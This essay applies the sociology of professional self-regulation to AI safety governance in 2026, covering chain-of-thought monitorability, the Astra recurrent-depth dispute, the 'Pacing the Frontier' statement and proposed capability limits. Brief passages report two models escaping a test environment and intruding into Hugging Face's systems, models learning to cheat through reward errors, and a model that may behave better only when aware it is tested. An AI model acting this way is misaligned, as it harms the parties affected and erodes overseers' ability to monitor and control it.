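# How professional communities change their safety norms against established self-regulation

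## What professional self-regulation is, and how it works in AI

Professional self-regulation means that the members of an occupation write the rules for their own work and judge whether their colleagues have kept them. Medicine and law are the standard examples. In England the College of Physicians and the Inns of Court originally policed doctors and barristers on their own. Governments have since set up statutory bodies to do much of that work, though the professions still appoint some of the members.

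A profession, in the strict sense, is an occupation with specialised knowledge whose members claim the right to judge one another's work. They share professional norms, which are written or unwritten expectations of how a member should act. Breaking a norm brings disapproval or a penalty. Many occupations also have a professional society, which is a membership body such as the IEEE for electrical engineers. The society usually publishes a code of ethics that states members' duties. A code may include duties that nobody enforces, and some strong norms appear in no code.

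Incumbent self-regulation is a field's existing system, in which its senior members, societies or employers write and enforce the rules. Conflict begins when other members come to think that those rules fail the affected public, the people outside the profession who bear the risk of its work, such as patients or families living below a dam. The dissenters then have to change norms that their own seniors or bosses often enforce.

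### The bargain behind autonomy

The American sociologist Eliot Freidson spent much of his career studying why outsiders accept professional self-regulation. His *Professionalism* (2001) contrasts three ways of running skilled work. Consumers control it in a free market, managers control it in a bureaucracy, and the specialised workers control it themselves under professionalism.

Freidson (1989), in *Theory and the Professions*, defined a profession as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and the work they do. Because crafts can also meet that definition, he added that professional work requires abstract knowledge, which recruits learn in a school as well as on the job. The school also pays some members of the profession to teach, which frees them to do research. The profession can therefore renew its own knowledge, while a craft has to fend off innovations from outside.

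Control of this kind comes close to monopoly, because only members may do certain tasks and only members may supervise and evaluate those who do them. Freidson pointed out that an occupation has no power of its own, only knowledge and skill, so its leaders have to persuade people who do have power, above all the state, to grant this control. They argue, roughly, that the work is valuable, dangerous in untrained hands, and so difficult that lay people cannot tell good work from bad. On this argument, customers cannot protect themselves by shopping around, so other practitioners have to judge the work.

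However, a monopoly invites abuse when customers cannot judge the product, and expertise alone will not persuade a government to allow one. The leaders therefore also promise to admit suitable people, train them in ethics and discipline those who betray the public's trust. Freidson saw codes of ethics as part of this promise, since they guide members and also show outsiders that the profession takes the danger of abuse seriously. Society grants autonomy in return for the profession's promise of competence and public protection, and can withdraw it. In a review of Freidson's earlier book, *Profession of Medicine*, Liam Donaldson concluded from it that a profession's autonomy depends on the tolerance and protection of the state.

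Freidson did not believe that professions keep their side of the bargain. He wrote that their claims are "rarely, if ever, matched by their actual performance", but that their privileges erode slowly. He attributed this to the social standing of professionals, the caution of people in power, the general dependence on credentials and the ambiguity of the evidence. Even after revolutions, the privileges came back in virtually every case. Freidson also complained that professionals dominate the interpretation of data about their own practice, so an outsider who suspects that a profession has broken the bargain will often struggle to show it.

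How much control professionals have over their daily work depends on who pays them. Professionals have most of the control when their clients are many, unorganised and individually weak, but clients have most of it when they are few, sophisticated and rich. Freidson's example came from a study of the Chicago bar by John Heinz and Edward Laumann, which found that lawyers in large corporate firms had more money and prestige than neighbourhood lawyers but less power over their clients. He noted that most engineers serve organisations. By this reasoning, an engineer with a single large employer has less control than a family doctor, however scarce the engineer's skills.

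### Rival occupations and rival segments

Freidson's account is better at explaining why self-regulation lasts than how it changes. Two other ideas from sociology help explain change, and they differ on where it happens.

*The System of Professions* (Andrew Abbott, 1988) describes how occupations compete for jurisdictions, the sets of tasks that others accept as theirs. In the 1920s, by Abbott's account, psychiatrists challenged lawyers for control over how society responds to crime. They relied largely on ideas, since an occupation that can redescribe a problem in its own terms (crime as illness) has a claim to treat it. A jurisdiction is harder to defend when its boundaries are vague. The task of deciding whether an AI model is safe has very vague boundaries, and company engineers, security specialists, outside evaluators and government agencies all have some claim to it.

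In "Professions in Process" (1961), Rue Bucher and Anselm Strauss objected to the usual picture of a profession as a community whose members share an identity, values and interests. They saw medicine, their main example, as a loose collection of "segments", groups that each have their own idea of what the work is for, and often their own methods and their own view of who counts as a colleague. They compared segments to social movements.

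The comparison suggests how a minority can change a profession without winning a vote. A new segment forms around a mission that its members think the rest of the field neglects. It needs a foothold in institutions (in practice, posts and budgets), recruits it can train in its own way, and outsiders who accept it as a legitimate voice of the profession. Bucher and Strauss found that conflicts between segments cluster around these matters. If the segment succeeds, its members join the committees, and the views they held as dissenters become ordinary good practice. On this view, a code of ethics reflects which segments were powerful when its drafters wrote it, and established self-regulation is rule by the segments that won earlier conflicts. The theory does not predict which segments will succeed, and some sociologists treat it as a supplement to the older picture of a profession as a cohesive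 community.

AI safety research looks much like such a segment. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes it as having a different mission from mainstream AI research. Mainstream researchers try to show what a system can do and report its average performance. Safety researchers try to show that certain catastrophic failures will never happen, so a 99.9% success rate can be bad news to them because they care about the remaining 0.1%. The two groups therefore disagree about what counts as sufficient evidence, not just about emphasis.

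Alignment researchers have not yet built the mutual checking that professions offer in exchange for trust. Navaie examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie, who is proposing a code for the field, classified the papers alone. Even so, the statistical upper bound on the share of papers citing such checks is about 28%, so independent verification is probably uncommon.

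### The arrangement in AI at the end of 2026

AI lacks most of the forms of control that Freidson attributes to a profession. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, whereas the law in the United States and Canada restricts some engineering practice to licensed engineers. AI has no disciplinary body that could bar a researcher from working. The IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, have codes of ethics, but a researcher can ignore the codes, or never join either society, and go on working.

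Conferences have more influence, because researchers want to publish in them. Besides adopting ethics rules, they have introduced reproducibility checklists and made it normal to release code and data, which Navaie counts among the mainstream field's real achievements. But a conference governs only what people submit to it, and the most powerful systems are now largely developed outside that process. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of its 2026 AI Index, reports that industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025. It adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems. Industry's share of models doesn't measure where researchers work, but it fits the common observation that most of the field's influential researchers now work for companies.

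Employers write the rules that matter most. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. In September 2023 several of them began to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test their models for severe risks and what safeguards they will apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, records that sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that four more joined later. METR counted twelve companies that had published one.

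The companies also amend these documents themselves. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023, five of them from 2026. No outside body has to approve a new version, though frequent revision may be sensible in a field that moves this fast. Enforcement is mostly internal as well. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its own Safety Advisory Group may review safety decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company also reports that it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because there was not enough time to meet its safety standards, so the internal process has some effect.

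The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks "have weak teeth". It noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller versions as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

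In Freidson's terms, AI research relies on abstract knowledge, as a profession does, but is controlled like a bureaucracy. Its incumbents are managers more than senior practitioners. The state never granted AI researchers autonomy as a group, and they never made a collective promise to the public, so a researcher who thinks the rules are inadequate has no obvious institution to appeal to.

### A test case: a model whose reasoning is harder to read

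A dispute in 2026 illustrates this. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step, so on hard problems it writes down intermediate results and reads them back in as input for later steps. Researchers call these notes the chain of thought. People can read them too, and companies use them to catch models that are cheating or planning something harmful.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked developers to weigh how their design decisions affect the ability to monitor the notes a model writes as it reasons. Companies train their reasoning models mainly by rewarding good final answers and do not grade the notes directly. The paper explains that the notes may therefore contain things that training would punish in an answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring misses some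 misbehaviour. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write the paper, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, then came close to making the idea a rule. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advised developers to treat monitorability as a key safety feature. For example, a developer might turn down a change that made a model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much harder to read. The brief added that other considerations could override this advice. By early 2026, the field widely endorsed the expectation that developers would protect monitorability, but had no penalty for breaching it.

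In September, reports appeared that OpenAI had built its new model, Astra, with a technique called recurrent depth. A language model normally passes information through its layers once before producing each piece of text. With recurrent depth, some information goes back to an earlier layer and through the stack again before the model produces text. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, a model with 100 layers used twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, while needing less memory and so costing less to run. The drawback is that the model does more of its reasoning before it writes anything down.

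Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that several experts thought Astra itself might remain readable enough, but feared that OpenAI had set a precedent that other companies would follow and take further. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the norm these critics wanted: no company should ever trade monitorability for performance, even a little, because the first small trade makes the next one easier.

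Pachocki answered that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and that monitoring might become harder anyway for reasons unrelated to architecture. Both sides have some evidence. OpenAI's own safety documentation for Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributed models' growing ability to reason without notes partly to some architectural changes and partly to better basic training, and its researchers expected monitoring to become harder as models scale. So a company that refused recurrent depth would slow the loss of monitorability but not stop it.

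Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, had been pressing inside OpenAI for industry-wide commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. OpenAI fired them around the start of October. They dispute the company's reasons, and Understanding AI quotes OpenAI's reply that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

A simplified version of the quarrel makes a better test than the episode itself, in which so many of the facts are in dispute. Suppose that a frontier AI company plans a design that will make its next model cheaper to run. Its own safety staff say that the design will make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. No law forbids it, and neither does any professional society. The managers reply that a rival will build it anyway, so that holding back would cost the company its lead and protect nobody. (The managers' reply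 is hypothetical. Pachocki's public defence of Astra was that OpenAI had kept the change small.)

The value of one company's restraint depends on whether its managers are right that a rival would adopt the design anyway. If they are right, restraint achieves little beyond a delay. But if other companies are waiting to see whether anyone gets away with it, as the experts in Kahn's report feared, the company that goes first starts the race it uses as an excuse. Staff can seldom tell which situation they are in, because companies now disclose so little about how they build their best models. The rival's engineers presumably hear the same argument from their own managers, and if a norm against the design held at both companies, the argument would be false.

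People in and around the field disagree about what the safety staff should do next. Some would leave the decision to the most accomplished researchers, who they think understand the risk best. Reformers would write a rule on monitorability into the codes of conferences and professional societies, and back members who follow it. Others want the staff to organise as employees, with or without a union, so that managers have to negotiate over the design. Others hold that engineers answer to the affected public, and that the people who bear the risk should have a say before the company builds anything. Some think a researcher who has lost the argument inside the company should leave and tell everyone else what is happening there.

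## The case for letting the field's leading experts set the rules

Supporters of expert rule hold that a field's most accomplished members should write its safety rules, at least while a danger is new. They argue that these experts see the danger first, can act before any law exists, and will be followed by other researchers who respect them. They also argue that the experts have good reason to be strict, because the state will take away their freedom to work if they fail. If they are right, no other group could protect the public as quickly or competently.

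### How well the premises hold

The strongest argument for letting leading experts set the rules is that they know the most. The danger of a new technique often lies in details that only its users know, and in AI the gap is wide because companies keep their best models private. For example, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had needed fewer, which its researchers could see before legislators could. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 (Synced), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), concluded that rules relying on computing power alone will miss more and more frontier models.

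However, insiders do not always see problems first. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

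Experts can also move faster than legislators. A law needs drafting, votes and an agency to enforce it, while a moratorium needs only a letter and people willing to honour it. Some politicians accept this argument. A September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly's website urged AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, since the technology would probably outpace government (New York State Assembly, 2026).

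It is less certain that peers will obey the rules experts set. Researchers care what their colleagues think of them, and in AI the best ones can choose their employer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effect is usually good but worries that candidates may name a practice to please their new employer. He adds that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race as well as to behave responsibly.

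The fear of losing the freedom to work is reasonable. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and government officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Both events showed how quickly the state can step in, though neither was a punishment for failed self-regulation. The whole field shares any loss of freedom, but the profit from a risky step goes to the company that takes it, so each company would do best by pressing on while the others were careful. The fourth premise therefore gives little support without the third, because experts who want to protect their field's freedom still have to get their rivals to join them.

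### Szilard and the silence on fission

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to set a rule for his field in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had discovered the previous December that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, and Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Europe for New York, saw that this might make a bomb possible. Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before* describes how he urged other physicists that spring to stop publishing new results on fission.

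Some refused, most famously Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group published measurements in April showing that each fission releases several neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Szilard then changed the plan so that scientists could still get credit for their discoveries. Authors would submit their papers as usual, so that the journals had a record of who had found what first, and editors would hold back the sensitive ones until they were safe to print. This removed one reason to refuse, but compliance was still voluntary.

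The moratorium on fission papers also alerted people it was meant to keep uninformed. Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues in the Soviet Union noticed that these papers were disappearing from the *Physical Review*. They took this as confirmation of what they already suspected and pressed officials harder to take the weapon seriously. Fuller compliance would have made the silence even easier to notice. A moratorium on publication works only if outsiders don't know there is something to publish.

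Szilard saw the danger early and acted before any government had a policy, so the case for experts holds up well on knowledge and speed. But the army enforced secrecy after the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme) took over the research in 1942, and officers then made the rules. After the war, the government used the classification system to silence critics, many of them physicists. The scientists lost control of their field, as the fourth premise predicts, though they would probably have lost it in wartime anyway.

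### The Berg letter and Asilomar

Biologists had more success with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms and copying it inside bacteria. In the spring of 1974 the Stanford biologist Paul Berg and a few colleagues met at MIT to discuss what could go wrong. A dangerous bacterium might acquire resistance to antibiotics, or a harmless one might pick up genes that cause cancer. David Baltimore, who hosted the meeting, recalled that "just the simple scenarios that you could write down on paper were frightening enough" for the group to want certain experiments stopped.

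That summer Berg's group published a short open letter in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on those experiments. By most accounts laboratories complied. Szilard, by contrast, had asked physicists to keep their results quiet. Berg's group also had official backing, because the National Academy of Sciences had asked it to organise a conference and draft recommendations for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology.

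The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Berg's committee invited about 150 people, almost all of them life scientists, from the United States and abroad. A few lawyers and some journalists also came, but the organisers invited nobody to represent the people who lived near the laboratories. They also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out the use of the technique in biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, two of the questions that most concerned outsiders.

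Within those limits the participants worked carefully. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each class to a level of containment. The safest experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice, and the riskier ones needed sealed cabinets and rooms with controlled airflow. For many of them the biologists also wanted a biological barrier, using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They judged a few experiments too dangerous for any facility then available. The conference recommended keeping the moratorium while this system was put in place.

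In June 1976 the federal government issued guidelines that drew heavily on the Asilomar recommendations. They applied to research that the NIH funded, so a laboratory that ignored them risked its grants. The experts wrote most of the rules in about two years, and the NIH enforced them through its control of funding, backing that Szilard had lacked.

Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that admirers of Asilomar give the scientists too much credit, because self-policing was a small part of a longer process in which cities such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings and wrote stricter rules of their own. They are right about the history, but the cities had a detailed scheme to debate because the biologists had produced one. It is harder to know whether the conditions of 1975 can recur. The field was small and based mostly in universities, one funder dominated it in the United States, and nobody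 yet had a product to sell.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026 employees of several frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI could make the world dramatically better but that nothing guaranteed this. They said the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that society might therefore need a way to buy time, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

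akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user made that day, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic had the most, with 533, followed by OpenAI with 330 and Google with 191. Executives signed beside their staff. Amodei's name is there, as are those of the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, along with many engineers and at least one recruiter. More people signed over the next few days, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

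Expert rule depends more on the experts' standing than on their number. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* notes that only a small share of the labs' employees signed the letter, but a much larger share of the biggest names did. It includes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

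*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) explains why the statement's signers appealed to the government. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. The signers had learned from Szilard's failure that they could not escape this by setting a good example, so they asked for an authority that could check on every company and hold them all to the same rules.

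The AI signers also asked less of themselves than Berg's group had. The biologists immediately gave up experiments they wanted to do, while the signers asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible later and did not commit to slowing anything. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but said it was "still softpedaling". He compared the signers to engineers who disagree over whether a bridge will collapse and open their joint statement with the bridge's benefits for commuters. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and probably right, because it let people with very different estimates of the danger sign. Both points seem fair. Experts who make a joint statement need wording that both their most and least worried members can accept, so the public learns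 less about how worried some of them are.

### A proposed limit and how to measure it

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal on 22 November. To pace development, companies need a shared measure of how far it has gone, and his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for using perplexity.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To measure how well it does this, researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log p over the whole text, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

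On OpenAI's own code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, to about 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, this is like going from choosing among about 2.7 equally likely options to choosing among about 2.1. After this seemingly small change, the recent model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

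He therefore proposed that companies agree on limits, using perplexity and other measures, and stay below each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to go on. One possible milestone would be a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up this idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing evolving limits on how far even perfectly aligned AI may exceed human intelligence. They said that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, with monitorability as the main test at the first. They presented shared standards as a way to stop cautious companies from losing out, and said that pausing OpenAI's most capable training in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

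Much of the proposal is still unspecified. Reuters found that Pachocki had not said what the milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). He had not set a first limit or a date either.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss makes a poor basis for a limit. Most of his evidence concerns reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. It can make a model far more capable without changing its loss at all. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*,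 reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside the first stage of training, so the two disagree mainly about how much that matters.

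Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game the measure. A developer under a cap could change the last part of pretraining to make the loss look worse without harming the finished product, and customers do not pay for low loss. But to score badly on a test of finished models, a company would have to sell a worse product or cheat in a way that an auditor might catch.

His remaining worry is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a scoring mistake in one can teach a model to cheat. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, where lower is better. Kaplan called this preliminary. The largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may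 have behaved better only because it was being observed. Four models from one company are also weak evidence.

Pachocki's cap is meant to address the risk that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan conceded that they can, but Synced reports that he expects the models used as monitors to improve as well. Instead of a cap, he would prefer to combine a capability score for finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitors and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results.

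The exchange is good evidence for the claim about experts' knowledge. Within two weeks, a rival's chief scientist had found practical faults in the proposed measure, some of which a legislator would probably have missed. It is weaker evidence that experts can agree, since the companies still had not agreed on a measure, let alone a limit.

### What the rule-makers stand to gain

The obvious objection is that these experts profit from the work they propose to regulate. It applied even to the biologists. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA technique in November 1974, between the Berg letter and Asilomar, and both inventors had signed the letter. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

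AI executives have far more money at stake. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, cites Anthropic, which announced on 30 November that it would delay the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is finished. Its shares rose about 7% that morning, though the author concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

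Some critics say that statements like "Pacing the Frontier" are marketing or a bid to capture the regulators. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed it, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signer he knows is sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because the alternative is frightening. He is probably right about most of his colleagues, since hundreds of people signed anonymously, which would be odd for a marketing campaign.

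Interests affect which questions even sincere experts think to ask. The biologists at Asilomar were sincere, but they postponed the questions of weapons and human genetics. Likewise, the AI proposals mostly cover when to pass the next limit and how to measure it, and the experts who drafted them mostly assume that development will continue.

A better reply is that a rule can be useful even if its author benefits from it, provided someone else can check compliance. The NIH could check the biologists it funded. Kaplan's outside evaluators might do the same for AI companies, if they can publish what they find and the companies cannot dismiss them. Without such a check, letting experts set the rules means trusting the same managers who set the deadlines.

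### A design that hides more of the reasoning

Supporters of expert rule would advise the safety staff in the test case to raise the cheaper, harder-to-monitor design with the leading researchers at their own company and its rival. If the companies' chief scientists agreed on a minimum standard of monitorability, and competition law allowed the agreement, managers could no longer argue that the rival would build the design anyway.

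A limit on perplexity would not be enough, because a company could stay well below it and still adopt the design for its low cost. Altman and Brockman's monitorability requirement comes closer, but it would apply only when a company wanted to pass a threshold, and nobody has yet said what the requirement would involve. Kaplan's tests of whether a model can evade its monitors would probably catch more if companies ran them before committing to a design.

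AI's leading experts already faced a similar situation in the dispute over Astra. Pachocki, a co-author of the 2025 paper on monitorability, may have been right that the change was small, but no body of experts had the job of deciding, and OpenAI went ahead on its own judgement. A biologist who broke the 1976 guidelines could lose an NIH grant, whereas in AI the funding comes from the company that wants to build the model.

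The safety staff in the test case are experts too, and on monitoring they may know more than a chief scientist who also has to get the product out. Supporters of expert rule therefore need to say whose expertise counts when the two disagree. If seniority decides, staff who lose the argument can do little except accept the decision.

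## The case for reform through codes and professional societies

Reformers would give those staff a rule to cite. They argue that members should take over the profession's institutions, mainly its societies and their committees, and write public safety into the code of ethics. An engineer who refused to approve a dangerous design would then be doing what the profession expects of everyone, and a manager who pressed for approval would be asking the engineer to commit misconduct.

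In 1877, Gabriel Leverich, the secretary of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), asked its board to declare it "unprofessional" for an engineer to continue a job after an employer had overruled him on a serious risk to life or property, according to Hoke (2007), ASCE's general counsel. The board refused. Most members thought that no respectable engineer would put business before safety, so the rule was needless and rather insulting. The board resolved that it was "inexpedient for this Society to instruct its members as to their duties".

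*Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) uses the space shuttle Challenger to explain what such a rule is for. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, unanimously advised against it because the cold might stop the booster seals from working. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, agreed with them, and the Space Center would not launch without the company's approval. Lund's boss then asked him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund changed his mind, and the shuttle exploded the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

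Luegenbiehl and Davis see a code as a contract between professionals, who can serve an ideal such as safe design better together than alone. A manager can get round one engineer's refusal by asking another, but not if nearly every engineer would refuse. Careful engineers then do not lose work to careless ones. However, by 1986 the main engineering codes had put public safety first for about ten years, and Lund still gave way.

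### The revolt of the engineers

American engineers tried to take over their societies in the 1910s. The historian Edwin Layton described this in his 1971 book *The Revolt of the Engineers*, and his *Frederick Haynes Newell and the Revolt of the Engineers* follows one of the leaders. Newell was the first director of the federal Reclamation Service, which built dams and irrigation works in the arid West. He fought local interests and his own superiors for years, with little or no help from the engineering societies, until the interior secretary dismissed him in December 1914.

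Morris Cooke was the leading reformer among the mechanical engineers. In 1908 he proposed a plan for their society, the ASME, to cooperate more closely with the public, which Humphreys, Williams and colleagues (1908) debated in print. He later ran Philadelphia's public works and fought the city's electricity company over its prices. Cooke wanted to reform the ASME from inside, while Newell wanted a single national body like the American Medical Association.

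Newell's programme included better professional ethics, a job bureau, new laws and publicity. More broadly, he hoped that engineers would plan society as they planned dams, and he once described human groups as machines "in which the wheels and bearings are men and not metal". Public safety was a fairly small part of his aims. Layton thinks that self-interest also drove the movement, since most engineers were employees who felt they deserved the standing of doctors and lawyers.

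Four large national societies stood in the way of reform. Layton calls them self-perpetuating oligarchies controlled by conservative cliques in New York. Many of their leaders had become businessmen or company executives. At the ASCE, the board controlled a committee that met in secret and nominated one candidate for each office. Only engineers in charge of works could become voting members, which excluded most civil engineers. Reformers tried and failed to democratise the society's constitution in 1909 and 1913.

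Newell decided to bypass the four societies. In 1916 delegates from forty engineering societies met and asked him to have a plan for unity drawn up. Shortly before he presented it in March 1917, the four societies announced a national council of their own. The conference responded only by asking them to admit other societies to the council, and they ignored the request until Newell began to win over the local societies himself.

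By then Newell had moved to the American Association of Engineers, a protest group of young engineers whose employers, often older engineers, used them as cheap labour. Under him and his deputy, C. E. Drayer, the association campaigned harder on pay and grew from 2,300 members in January 1919 to 20,000 in September 1920. Its growth frightened the old societies into offering real change. Cooke and other reformers, who distrusted Newell, persuaded the societies to replace their council with a more representative federation. Newell failed to win a special place in the federation for his association, and then sided with ASCE conservatives to keep the ASCE out.

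This helped to ruin the federation, and Newell gained nothing from it. Rivals took over his own association in 1921 and abolished his post. The wartime enthusiasm for planning had passed, and young engineers were better off once inflation ended, so they had less reason to pay their dues. Membership eventually settled at about 5,000. The reformers had built their mass following mainly on discontent over pay, and they lost it when that discontent faded.

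Later historians have revised parts of this account. Kline (2008), in *From Progressivism to Engineering Studies*, still treats Layton's book as a classic, but says newer work on class, gender and politics has changed and extended its view of how engineers became a profession. Sinclair, in *Local History and National Culture*, complained that the literature was mostly about the profession's central figures and the organisations they set up. Mannikkö (1997), in *Brothers Professionally and Socially*, studied the local engineering clubs of the late nineteenth century and found the supposed political passivity of later engineers especially puzzling. These criticisms matter for anyone who takes the revolt as a model, because Newell's papers and speeches show what he wanted from a national society but are poor evidence of what the 20,000 wanted.

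### How the codes changed

The early codes said much more about clients and fellow engineers than about the public. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers, a predecessor of the IEEE, adopted one in 1912 after six years of debate. Under it, an engineer who found a dangerous defect had to try to remedy it and tell the client or employer, but was supposed to keep technical criticism out of the newspapers. The ASCE's 1914 code had rules against undercutting another engineer's fees and boastful advertising, and none about the public. The wording then changed as follows:

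| Date | Code | What the engineer owed, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | American Institute of Electrical Engineers | protecting the client's or employer's interests was "his first professional obligation" |
| 1914 | ASCE | to act for clients as "a faithful agent or trustee" |
| 1924 | American Association of Engineers | to "regard his duty to the public welfare as paramount to all other obligations" |
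| 1946–47 | Engineers' Council for Professional Development (ECPD), an umbrella body | "due regard for the safety of life and health of public and employees" |
| 1974 | ECPD, revised | to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" |
| 1976 | ASCE | the ECPD's 1974 words |

The association that Newell had led made the public welfare "paramount" fifty years before the large societies did, but by 1924 it was shrinking and had little influence over them. The reformers found it easier to write such a rule than to win control of an influential society.

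Outside pressure drove much of the reform in the 1970s. Hoke (2011) explains that the Justice Department told the ASCE that its ban on competing on price broke antitrust law, so the society had to amend its code and set up a committee to review the rest. Scandals made members more willing to go further, above all the resignation of US vice-president Spiro Agnew in a kickback case that involved an engineering contract. The board endorsed a draft of the revised code in April 1975 and gave final approval on 25 September 1976.

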